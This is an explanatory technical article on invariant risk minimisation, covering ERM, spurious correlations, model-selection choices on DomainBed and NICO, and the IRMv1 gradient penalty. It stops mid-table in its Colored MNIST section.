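# Invariant risk minimisation and its weak results on context-biased benchmarks such as NICO

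## Empirical risk minimisation, context and spurious correlation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method as a remedy for image classifiers that recognise an object by its surroundings, as they often do. IRM did well on Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted digits. On NICO, a collection of photographs labelled with both object and context, it has matched ordinary training or done slightly worse.

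### Risk and ordinary training

Training starts from examples, each a pair of an input $x$ (a picture, say) and a label $y$ (the name of what the picture shows). A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss on a given distribution of data $P$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the distribution itself, only a sample of $n$ examples from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the sample, which is

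$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is what most people mean by training a model. If the training examples came from several places, ERM pools them and ignores where each one came from. It makes sense as long as future data follow the same distribution as the sample. If the distribution changes, a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on the new data.

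*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits a model into two parts. The representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. In a neural network, the classifier is typically the last layer and the representation is everything before it.

### Cows, camels and backgrounds

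Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has reached a low training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

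Real systems make the same mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. They also trained classifiers on pictures from camera traps, the fixed cameras that wildlife biologists leave in the field. The error was 19.06% at locations that had supplied training pictures and 41.04% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera angle also change with the location. The problem has not gone away with larger models. According to *Partition-Aware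 Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), vision-language models may keep relying on the background even when the object is missing or ambiguous.

An example adapted from Li (2026), *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, with numbers chosen for the cow example, shows why low training error can lead to this result. Suppose a model has two cues, the animal's shape and the background, and each one points to "cow" or "camel". The training pictures come in equal numbers from two countries. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from the other. Shape gives the right answer in 75% of pictures everywhere, since some animals are distant or half hidden. Suppose also that the two cues err independently.

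On the pooled data, a model that follows the background is wrong 15% of the time and a model that follows the shape is wrong 25% of the time, so ERM selects the background. Combining the cues does not help, because when they disagree, the background is right more often in the training data. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a standard linear classifier, switches to the background as soon as the background's average correlation with the label in training exceeds that of the shape (here 0.7 against 0.5).

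How much this hurts depends on the test pictures:

| Share of pictures where background matches animal | Error when following background | Error when following shape |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (pooled training data) | 15% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 25% |

A model can rely on the background without harm if the test data resemble the training data closely enough. In this example, the background is a worse guide than shape only when it matches in fewer than 75% of pictures. Relying on it is dangerous when the stable cue is also the weaker one. If shape were a perfect guide, Li finds, the same kind of training would still give the background some weight but would misclassify nothing.

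### Environments and the worst case

The two countries in the example are two environments. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Context, by contrast, is what an image shows besides the object's class, such as background, colour or pose. Pictures from a country where 80% of the cows stand on grass form an environment, and grass is one of the several contexts it contains.

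The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different distribution than the training data, such as images of cows on beaches.

Pooling data from different environments hides which cues are stable. The background is 80% reliable in one country and 90% in the other, while the shape is 75% reliable in both. In the pooled data, the background is 85% reliable and the shape 75%, so the background looks like the better cue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely destroy this sort of information. The original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling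 hides which features of a digit are stable from one writer to the next.

What should a model aim for, if not low pooled error? Arjovsky and colleagues set the goal of a low risk in the worst environment:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is a large set of related environments, many of them unobserved. If in the cow example this set includes every possible share of matching backgrounds, the worst-case error is 100% for following the background and 25% for following the shape. Shape is therefore the better choice under this goal, even though it gives more errors in both training environments. Adopting the goal means accepting higher error on familiar data to limit the error in new environments.

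No one can measure risk in environments that have supplied no data. Minimising the worst risk among the training environments does not solve the problem, because the background's worst error in the two countries is 20%, which is still lower than 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. It therefore tends to share ERM's fault. Generalising from the training environments to unseen ones requires an assumption, and IRM's is that relations which stay the same across the training environments will also hold in new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that such assumptions cannot be tested in advance, and nor can ERM's assumption that the future will look like the sample.

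### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of sorting relations by their stability comes from causal statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that, given all of a target's direct causes, the target's distribution stays the same when an experimenter disturbs any variable except the target itself. To find the causes, the method takes data from several experiments and tests, for every subset of the measured variables, whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in every experiment. It reports as causes the variables common to every subset that passes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more after knockouts than before, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis took account of a second gene. With only one environment, the method reports no causes because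 there are no differences between environments to test.

This approach is hard to apply to photographs, where the measured variables are pixels and no single pixel causes a picture to be of a cow in any useful sense. Searching every subset of them is also infeasible, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in the benchmarks, contains 150,528 numbers, and each additional number doubles the count of subsets. Peters and colleagues also work mainly with linear models, though they sketch nonlinear extensions. IRM keeps the requirement of stability but applies it to features that the model learns, so nobody has to list the variables beforehand.

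### How researchers score and tune OOD methods

Researchers typically train a model on some environments and report its accuracy on another. With PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, they usually test on each style in turn and average the results. For NICO, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) kept one fixed split in *OoD-Bench*, because rotating the environments would have destroyed the contrast they had built between training and test.

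Every method also has settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate or, for IRM, how strongly to enforce stability. Researchers try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on validation data held back from training. These data normally resemble the test data, but in an OOD study that would reveal information about the test distribution, so researchers have to decide where to get them.

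One option is to hold back part of each training environment for validation. This needs no extra data, but it assumes that the test data will resemble the training data. In the cow example, a model that follows the background would score 85% and one that follows shape would score 75%, so validation would discard the model that an OOD method is supposed to produce. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid such validation where spurious correlations are strong. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) provides less stark evidence. Validation on familiar data missed the best configuration for at least one OOD test set in five of six searches, although some of the losses were too small to matter.

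Another option is to validate on a separate OOD set, which follows neither the training nor the test distribution. On pictures in which the background matches half the time, the model that follows shape would score 75% and the one that follows background would score 50%. This approach assumes that a model that does well on one unfamiliar distribution will do well on the next. Where no such set exists, researchers can leave out each training environment in turn and validate on it. With two training environments, however, each run trains on only one, so a method that works by comparing environments has nothing to compare.

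The last option, called oracle selection, is to validate on data from the test environment, which leaks information about the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method, but they report its results because it gives an idea of what better tuning might achieve. They limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test data.

The choice can decide a comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test bed for OOD methods, and ran nine of them on seven datasets under the same conditions. The results for ERM and IRM, in per cent accuracy, were:

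| Validation data | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | Mean of seven datasets: ERM | Mean of seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points with test-environment validation but has no lead with training-environment validation. The choice of validation also reverses their overall ranking, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM stays ahead by nearly two points on average, even with test-environment validation. None of the eight rival methods beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any of the three validation rules.

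The choice of tuning data also affects methods other than IRM. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on small images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Training on randomly perturbed copies of the inputs barely improved on ERM when it was tuned on clean images, with an error of 25.0% against 25.1%. Its error fell to 22.4% when it was tuned on other kinds of corruption, and to 20.9% when it was tuned on the test corruptions themselves.

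Comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for how the models were tuned. Ye and colleagues used test-environment validation for Colored MNIST, where IRM reached 60.2% and ERM 29.9%, so some of IRM's lead may come from the tuning. For NICO they used a separate OOD validation set, and IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, a difference well inside the standard errors of about two points. Tuning does not obviously explain the NICO result, because the validation set showed each class equally often in every context, and a model that ignored context should have done well on it. IRM is meant to produce such models, so its lack of a clear advantage on NICO still needs explaining.

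## The invariance principle behind IRM

IRM makes one demand on the features that a model uses: the best way to turn them into a prediction must be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues put this into a definition. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if a single classifier $w$ is optimal in all of them at once:

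$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every environment } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

If cows and camels are equally common in both countries of the cow example, the best classifier that uses only the background gives a picture with grass an 80% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second. No such classifier is best in both, so the background fails the test. Shape passes because the best classifier that uses only shape gives a picture of a cow-shaped animal a 75% chance of showing a cow in both countries.

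Whether the definition excludes the background depends on the loss function. If the loss only counted mistakes, "grass means cow" would be the best use of the background in both countries, and the background would count as invariant under the definition. Squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) also penalise a classifier for answering 80% where the true figure is 90%.

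### Conditional expectations and overlapping supports

With these two losses, the definition becomes a statement about averages. Suppose the representation has the value $h$. Under squared loss, the expected loss of answering $w(h)$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - w(h))^2 \mid \Phi(X)=h\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \Phi(X)=h) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h] - w(h)\big)^2$$

The classifier does not affect the first part, and the second is zero when $w(h)$ equals the conditional expectation of $Y$. Cross-entropy has the same minimiser. With labels coded 0 and 1, a true probability $p$ and a predicted probability $q$, the expected loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q=p$, and $p$ is the conditional expectation of $Y$.

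One unrestricted classifier can therefore be optimal in environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every $h$ that lies in the support of $\Phi(X)$ in both environments. The support is the set of values that a variable can take in a given environment.

The restriction to shared values matters because a value that never occurs in an environment adds nothing to the risk there, whatever the classifier predicts for it. If two environments have no feature values in common, comparing them rules out nothing. Suppose one country supplied only pictures with grass, 90% of them cows, and the other only pictures with sand, 10% of them cows. A classifier that predicts a 90% chance of a cow on grass and a 10% chance on sand is optimal in both countries. The background then elicits an invariant predictor, so IRM's constraint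 does not exclude it. IRM can identify a background as unstable only if that background appears in at least two environments with a different mix of animals.

Arjovsky and colleagues mention two ways around this difficulty. One is to look for features whose supports overlap. The other, which they adopt, is to allow only simple classifiers, such as linear ones. A straight line fitted to one range of values also determines the predictions outside that range, so environments can constrain each other without sharing any values. However, the test then compares the best linear fits, which can agree even where the conditional expectations differ.

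### The two-level problem

Invariance alone does not make a predictor useful. A representation that turns every picture into the same value passes the test whenever the share of cows is the same everywhere, and it says nothing about any particular picture. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi), \qquad \text{where } w \text{ lies in } W_e(\Phi) = \arg\min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for each } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

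Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $W_e(\Phi)$ is the set of best classifiers for $\Phi$ in environment $e$. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking whether a representation is admissible requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment. IRMv1, the practical version, replaces the constraints with a gradient penalty.

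Without its constraints, and with environments of equal size, IRM is the same as ERM. The exact IRM solution therefore cannot have a lower training risk than the exact ERM solution, so any advantage of IRM must appear in new environments.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1)$$

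The arrows show that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

A least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives 20/21 in the first and 40/41 in the second. With both variables, the weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ are

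$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1},\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)$$

or (1/11, 10/11) in the first environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the second. The reason is that $Y$ lies within a variance of $\sigma^2$ of $X_1$ but within a variance of only 1 of $X_2$, and regression trusts the closer variable more. ERM on equal amounts of pooled data behaves as if $\sigma^2$ were 15 and arrives at (1/16, 15/16).

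Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments, and in training it is by far the worst of these rules. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the pooled rule stays below 1 in both. The order changes when something happens to $X_2$. The table gives the mean squared error of each rule in a test environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$:

| $X_2$ at test | $X_1$ alone | Fitted at $\sigma^2=10$ | Pooled ERM | Fitted at $\sigma^2=20$ |
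|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Noise variance 20 instead of 1 | 10 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 10 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Fixed at 100 | 10 | 8,283 | 8,808 | 9,089 |

As $X_2$ is fixed at larger and larger values, the error of every rule that uses it grows without limit, so only the rule based on $X_1$ alone has a finite worst-case error. But the variance of the noise in $X_2$ has to grow from 1 to more than 11 before that rule has a lower error than pooled ERM.

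It is also possible to check that the two-level problem has the right solution here, at least among linear rules. If $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ is an invariant predictor, then multiplying it by some constant cannot improve it in either environment. For squared loss, this means that the average square of the prediction must equal the average of the prediction times $Y$, which works out as

$$\sigma^2\,(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2) + v_2^2 = 0$$

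The equation has to hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so $v_2$ is 0, and $v_1$ must then be 0 or 1. The predictor therefore outputs either zero for every input or $X_1$. The second option has the lower training risk, so it is the IRM solution.

### Why other ways of comparing environments miss the rule

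Other methods also use data from several environments, but they fail on this example. Minimising the worst training risk gives the rule fitted in the noisier environment, (1/21, 20/21), because that rule has a larger error there than in the quieter one. It gives $X_2$ even more weight than ERM does. A variant first subtracts the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate, but this only moves the solution to the rule fitted in the quieter environment, (1/11, 10/11).

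The remaining methods, like IRM, require something to match across the environments. What they compare makes all the difference. In each cell below, the first number belongs to the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and the second to the one with $\sigma^2=20$:

| Quantity compared | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best linear prediction of $Y$ from this variable | 1 and 1 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
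| Variance of the variable | 10 and 20 | 21 and 41 |
| Variance of the variable given $Y$ | 5 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Variance of what the prediction leaves unexplained | 10 and 20 | 0.952 and 0.976 |

Feature matching, a common technique in domain adaptation (the adjustment of a model to a new source of data), looks for a representation with the same distribution in every environment. Neither variable qualifies, and nor does any weighted sum of the two except zero. The technique can also do harm when the classes change in frequency. Suppose that cows make up half the pictures in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier with matched features has to answer "cow" equally often in both. If it is perfect in the first, it can be right on at most 60% of the pictures in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who use this example, put the ceiling at 20%, apparently a slip.)

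A refinement matches the distribution of the features separately for each value of $Y$. In this example, it would wrongly keep the effect, $X_2$, and discard the cause, $X_1$, because the distribution of $X_2$ given $Y$ is the same in both environments, while that of $X_1$ given $Y$ is not.

Invariant causal prediction compares the residuals, the part of $Y$ that a regression leaves unexplained. The residuals of the correct rule have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method rejects it. A few dozen examples per environment are enough to detect that difference. The residuals of the pooled rule have variances of 0.92 and 0.96, and telling those apart takes thousands of examples.

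IRM avoids these errors because it compares only the best prediction across environments and lets the noise around it vary. This weaker requirement also has a drawback. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) points out that methods that compare only regression coefficients may accept more sets of variables as invariant, and so need stronger conditions to single out the causes.

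### Valid interventions and direct causes

The invariant rule in the example is also the causal one, because $X_1$ produces $Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues generalise this with a structural equation model, a list of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and creates a new environment.

Not every intervention is fair to a predictor. If someone reverses the way $Y$ responds to $X_1$, nothing learnt beforehand will help. An intervention therefore counts as valid under three conditions:

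- No variable ends up causing itself through a loop.
- The expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same.
- The variance of $Y$ given its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ may change in any way, and the noise in $Y$ may change within limits. Invariant causal prediction does not allow the noise in $Y$ to change.

Arjovsky and colleagues state, without including a proof, that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it predicts the expected value of $Y$ from its direct causes. The second condition guarantees that the relation between $Y$ and its direct causes holds in every environment. An invariant predictor cannot use an effect of $Y$, because a valid intervention can remove the effect's relation to $Y$ or reverse its sign. It cannot omit a direct cause either, because an intervention can shift that cause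 and change $Y$ while the remaining features stay the same. Even the constant prediction of zero, which met the invariance requirement in the two training environments, fails it once an intervention sets $X_1$ to 5.

The principle concerns invariance across every valid intervention, but a training set contains only a few, and a relation that holds under those can fail under a new one. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if there are enough sufficiently varied training environments, invariance across them implies invariance across all valid environments.

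It is less clear how the causal account applies to photographs. On one view, the cow causes the pixels, so the features a network extracts are effects of the label, like $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues instead that the pixels cause the label, because people produce the labels by looking at the pictures. If the annotators label in nearly the same way everywhere, the relation between the whole picture and its label is already invariant. A representation that keeps all the information in the picture then satisfies IRM's constraint, and the students conclude that ERM has a good chance of succeeding. ERM may still fail on types of pictures that no training environment contained.

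### Support and doubt since 2019

The 2019 paper did not prove that solving the two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu proved this in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), including for nonlinear models. They split the input into a part $X_1$, whose relation to $Y$ is the same in every environment, and a part $X_2$, whose relation to $Y$ can be anything.

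The proof first shows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the best prediction from $X_1$, because $X_2$ is pure noise in at least one environment. It then shows that an invariant representation must ignore $X_2$. If the representation depended on $X_2$, one could construct two environments in which $X_2$ is related to $Y$ in opposite ways, so the same feature value would predict different values of $Y$ in each. Minimising the training risk among predictors that ignore $X_2$ gives the best prediction from $X_1$.

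The theorem needs several conditions, and some of them are demanding:

- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu say that this does not hold in general, and they leave open when it does.
- The training environments together must cover every possible value of $X_1$.
- The feature space must be large enough to hold $X_1$.
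- In regression, the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ must have a continuous density. In classification, every value of $X_1$ must leave at least two labels possible.

The condition on classification excludes clear photographs, in which the shape of the animal determines the label. The theorem also requires the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ to stay fixed, so it does not apply to the example above, where the noise changes. It does not cover IRMv1 either. It does show that the principle is coherent, because solving the two-level problem gives the right answer if the training environments reveal every unstable relation. Most of the practical difficulty lies in obtaining environments that do so.

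*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) goes further and claims that any solution of the IRM problem recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. This adds little support, because the one-sentence proof relies on a "Theorem 1" of Arjovsky and colleagues, whose paper has no Theorem 1 and guarantees generalisation only for linear models.

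Stable features may also differ from causes in practice. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that methods which penalise instability can keep an effect of $Y$ if no intervention in the data disturbs it. They also prove that, even with two environments and linear models, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Their result is about choosing among given variables, whereas IRM learns its features, but it makes a general and efficient method for finding invariances seem unlikely.

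Gu and colleagues add that an invariant model is conservative by design, since it ignores a varying cue such as the background even where that cue would help. They propose a method with a setting that moves the model gradually from the pooled solution to the invariant one.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested causal features on real data from 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used existing research to identify the features that influence each target. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature were more accurate than models trained only on the causal ones, both on familiar data and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. IRM typically performed about as well as standard models restricted to causal features. Nastl and Hardt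 do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its assumptions.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many other features it barely changed. Either some labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were interfering. In their simulation, the causal model did worse than the alternative when the other features kept their relation to the target, and better when that relation reversed. The 16 tasks are therefore weak evidence against the invariance principle itself, since the features chosen as causal were often not the stable ones. They are better evidence that changes between real domains are often too mild for a causal model to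 have an advantage.

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, gives a mixed verdict on the method in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay published in November that defends invariance as a better mark of truth than probability. If a language model's training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the claim becomes probable, but it does not hold up across independent sources. For cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, he restates IRM's condition as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, meaning that once the features are known, the environment $E$ gives no further information about the label. The argument is philosophical, and the essay reports no new experiments.

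Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited". He partly blames the labels, because each one carries only a few bits of information and many different mechanisms fit them equally well. He also acknowledges that there is no general recipe for choosing the environments. Finally, he argues that the two-level problem is too hard to solve directly, so researchers had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1.

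## IRMv1, the gradient penalty used in practice

IRMv1 replaces the two-level problem with a single loss that a neural network can minimise by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it for squared loss and linear classifiers, where the best classifier has an explicit formula, and then extend the result to other losses and deep networks.

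### From a constraint to a penalty

IRM's constraint is that the classifier $w$ must be the best one in every environment. Gradient descent cannot easily enforce a condition like that, but it can reduce a number that measures how badly $w$ fails it:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, D(w, \Phi, e)$$

The penalty $D$ is zero when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$ and positive otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $D$ counts relative to the training loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

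The obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the environment. For least squares, that classifier is

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

Arjovsky and colleagues use their example with one cause and one effect to show why this choice fails. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales the effect, and let the classifier be $(1, 0)$, which uses only the cause. The correct value of $c$ is 0. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best classifier for these features is $(1/11,\ 10/(11c))$, because regression compensates for a small $c$ with a large weight. As $c$ approaches zero, that weight and the distance between the two classifiers grow without limit. At exactly $c = 0$, the second feature is always zero, $(1, 0)$ becomes optimal and the distance drops to zero.

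The remedy is to avoid the matrix inverse. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so the penalty can measure by how much $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \big\|^2$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum in the right place:

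| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

An optimiser that starts at $c = 1$ and reduces the distance will increase $c$ and move away from the answer, whereas one that uses the normal equations will move towards it.

### Fixing the classifier at 1.0

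Training could still drive the new penalty, $D_{\text{lin}}$, towards zero by rescaling the features and the classifier, without making anything invariant. For example, dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying the classifier by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks $D_{\text{lin}}$ by a factor of 10,000.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. In principle this loses no generality, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. They can even choose $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which uses only the first feature.

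That looks too simple to work, but for linear models they prove that it does. A linear predictor $v$ is optimal in every environment on top of some representation exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

(for convex, differentiable risks). The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when one scales the whole predictor up or down. The earlier solution of the example used the same condition. One output multiplied by the number 1.0 is therefore enough to check a linear predictor for invariance, and the penalty becomes the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that number:

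$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

This is IRMv1. $\Phi$ is now the entire network, including its last layer, and $w$ is a fixed dummy that multiplies every output.

For squared loss, the derivative is $2\,(\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y])$, so its square is $D_{\text{lin}}$ up to a constant factor. For cross-entropy with two classes, the network's output $h$ is a logit, the log-odds it gives to label 1, and the derivative is

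$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(h) - Y)\,h\big], \qquad s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}$$

A positive value means the network is overconfident in that environment, since shrinking all its logits a little would lower the loss. A negative value means it is underconfident. The penalty is zero when the overall level of confidence is right in every environment.

The penalty weight has to be surprisingly large. In the example with one cause and one effect, it is possible to calculate which linear rule minimises IRMv1 given unlimited data from both environments:

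| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ (cause) | Weight on $X_2$ (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The weight on $X_2$ shrinks slowly because the penalty grows with roughly the fourth power of that weight. Halving a small weight cuts the penalty by a factor of about 16, so the penalty is almost zero even while the model still relies slightly on the effect.

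### Computing the penalty from mini-batches

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data. The square of a sample average is, on average, larger than the square of the true average, and the excess equals the variance of the sample average. In the example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the invariant rule has a true derivative of zero, but the squared derivative estimated from 100 examples averages 4. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this adds an average of 40,000 to the loss of the invariant rule, whose risk is 10.

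Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by multiplying the derivatives from two separate mini-batches of the same environment. Because the errors of the two samples are independent, the product has the right average. A single estimate is still noisy and can even be negative. In outline, one training run looks like this:

```
for each training step:
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
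        draw two separate mini-batches A and B from e
        w = 1.0
        loss_A = average loss of w * Phi(x) on A
        loss_B = average loss of w * Phi(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
        g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
        risk = risk + (loss_A + loss_B) / 2
        penalty = penalty + g_A * g_B
    weight = small value during warm-up, lambda afterwards
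    update Phi to reduce risk + weight * penalty
```

The inner loop needs the environment labels because it computes a separate derivative for each environment. The update differentiates through `g_A` and `g_B`, so it involves second derivatives, which standard software computes automatically. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code weights the risk by 0.00001 and the penalty by 1, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

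### Colored MNIST

The 2019 paper tests IRMv1 in two experiments. One extends the example to ten causes and ten effects and has eight versions, some with hidden common causes or with the variables mixed together. IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude below ERM's.

The other experiment is Colored MNIST, which tests whether a neural network can ignore a colour that predicts the label better than the digit does. Arjovsky and colleagues build it from the handwritten digits of MNIST in three steps:

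1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip, so the shape of a digit predicts the final label correctly only 75% of the time.
3. Each image becomes red or green according to its final label, except that the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

These are the proportions of the cow example, with colour in the place of the background. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ supports log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when the two labels are equally common:

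| Feature | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | $\ln 4 = 1.39$ | $\ln 9 = 2.20$ | $-\ln 9 = -2.20$ |
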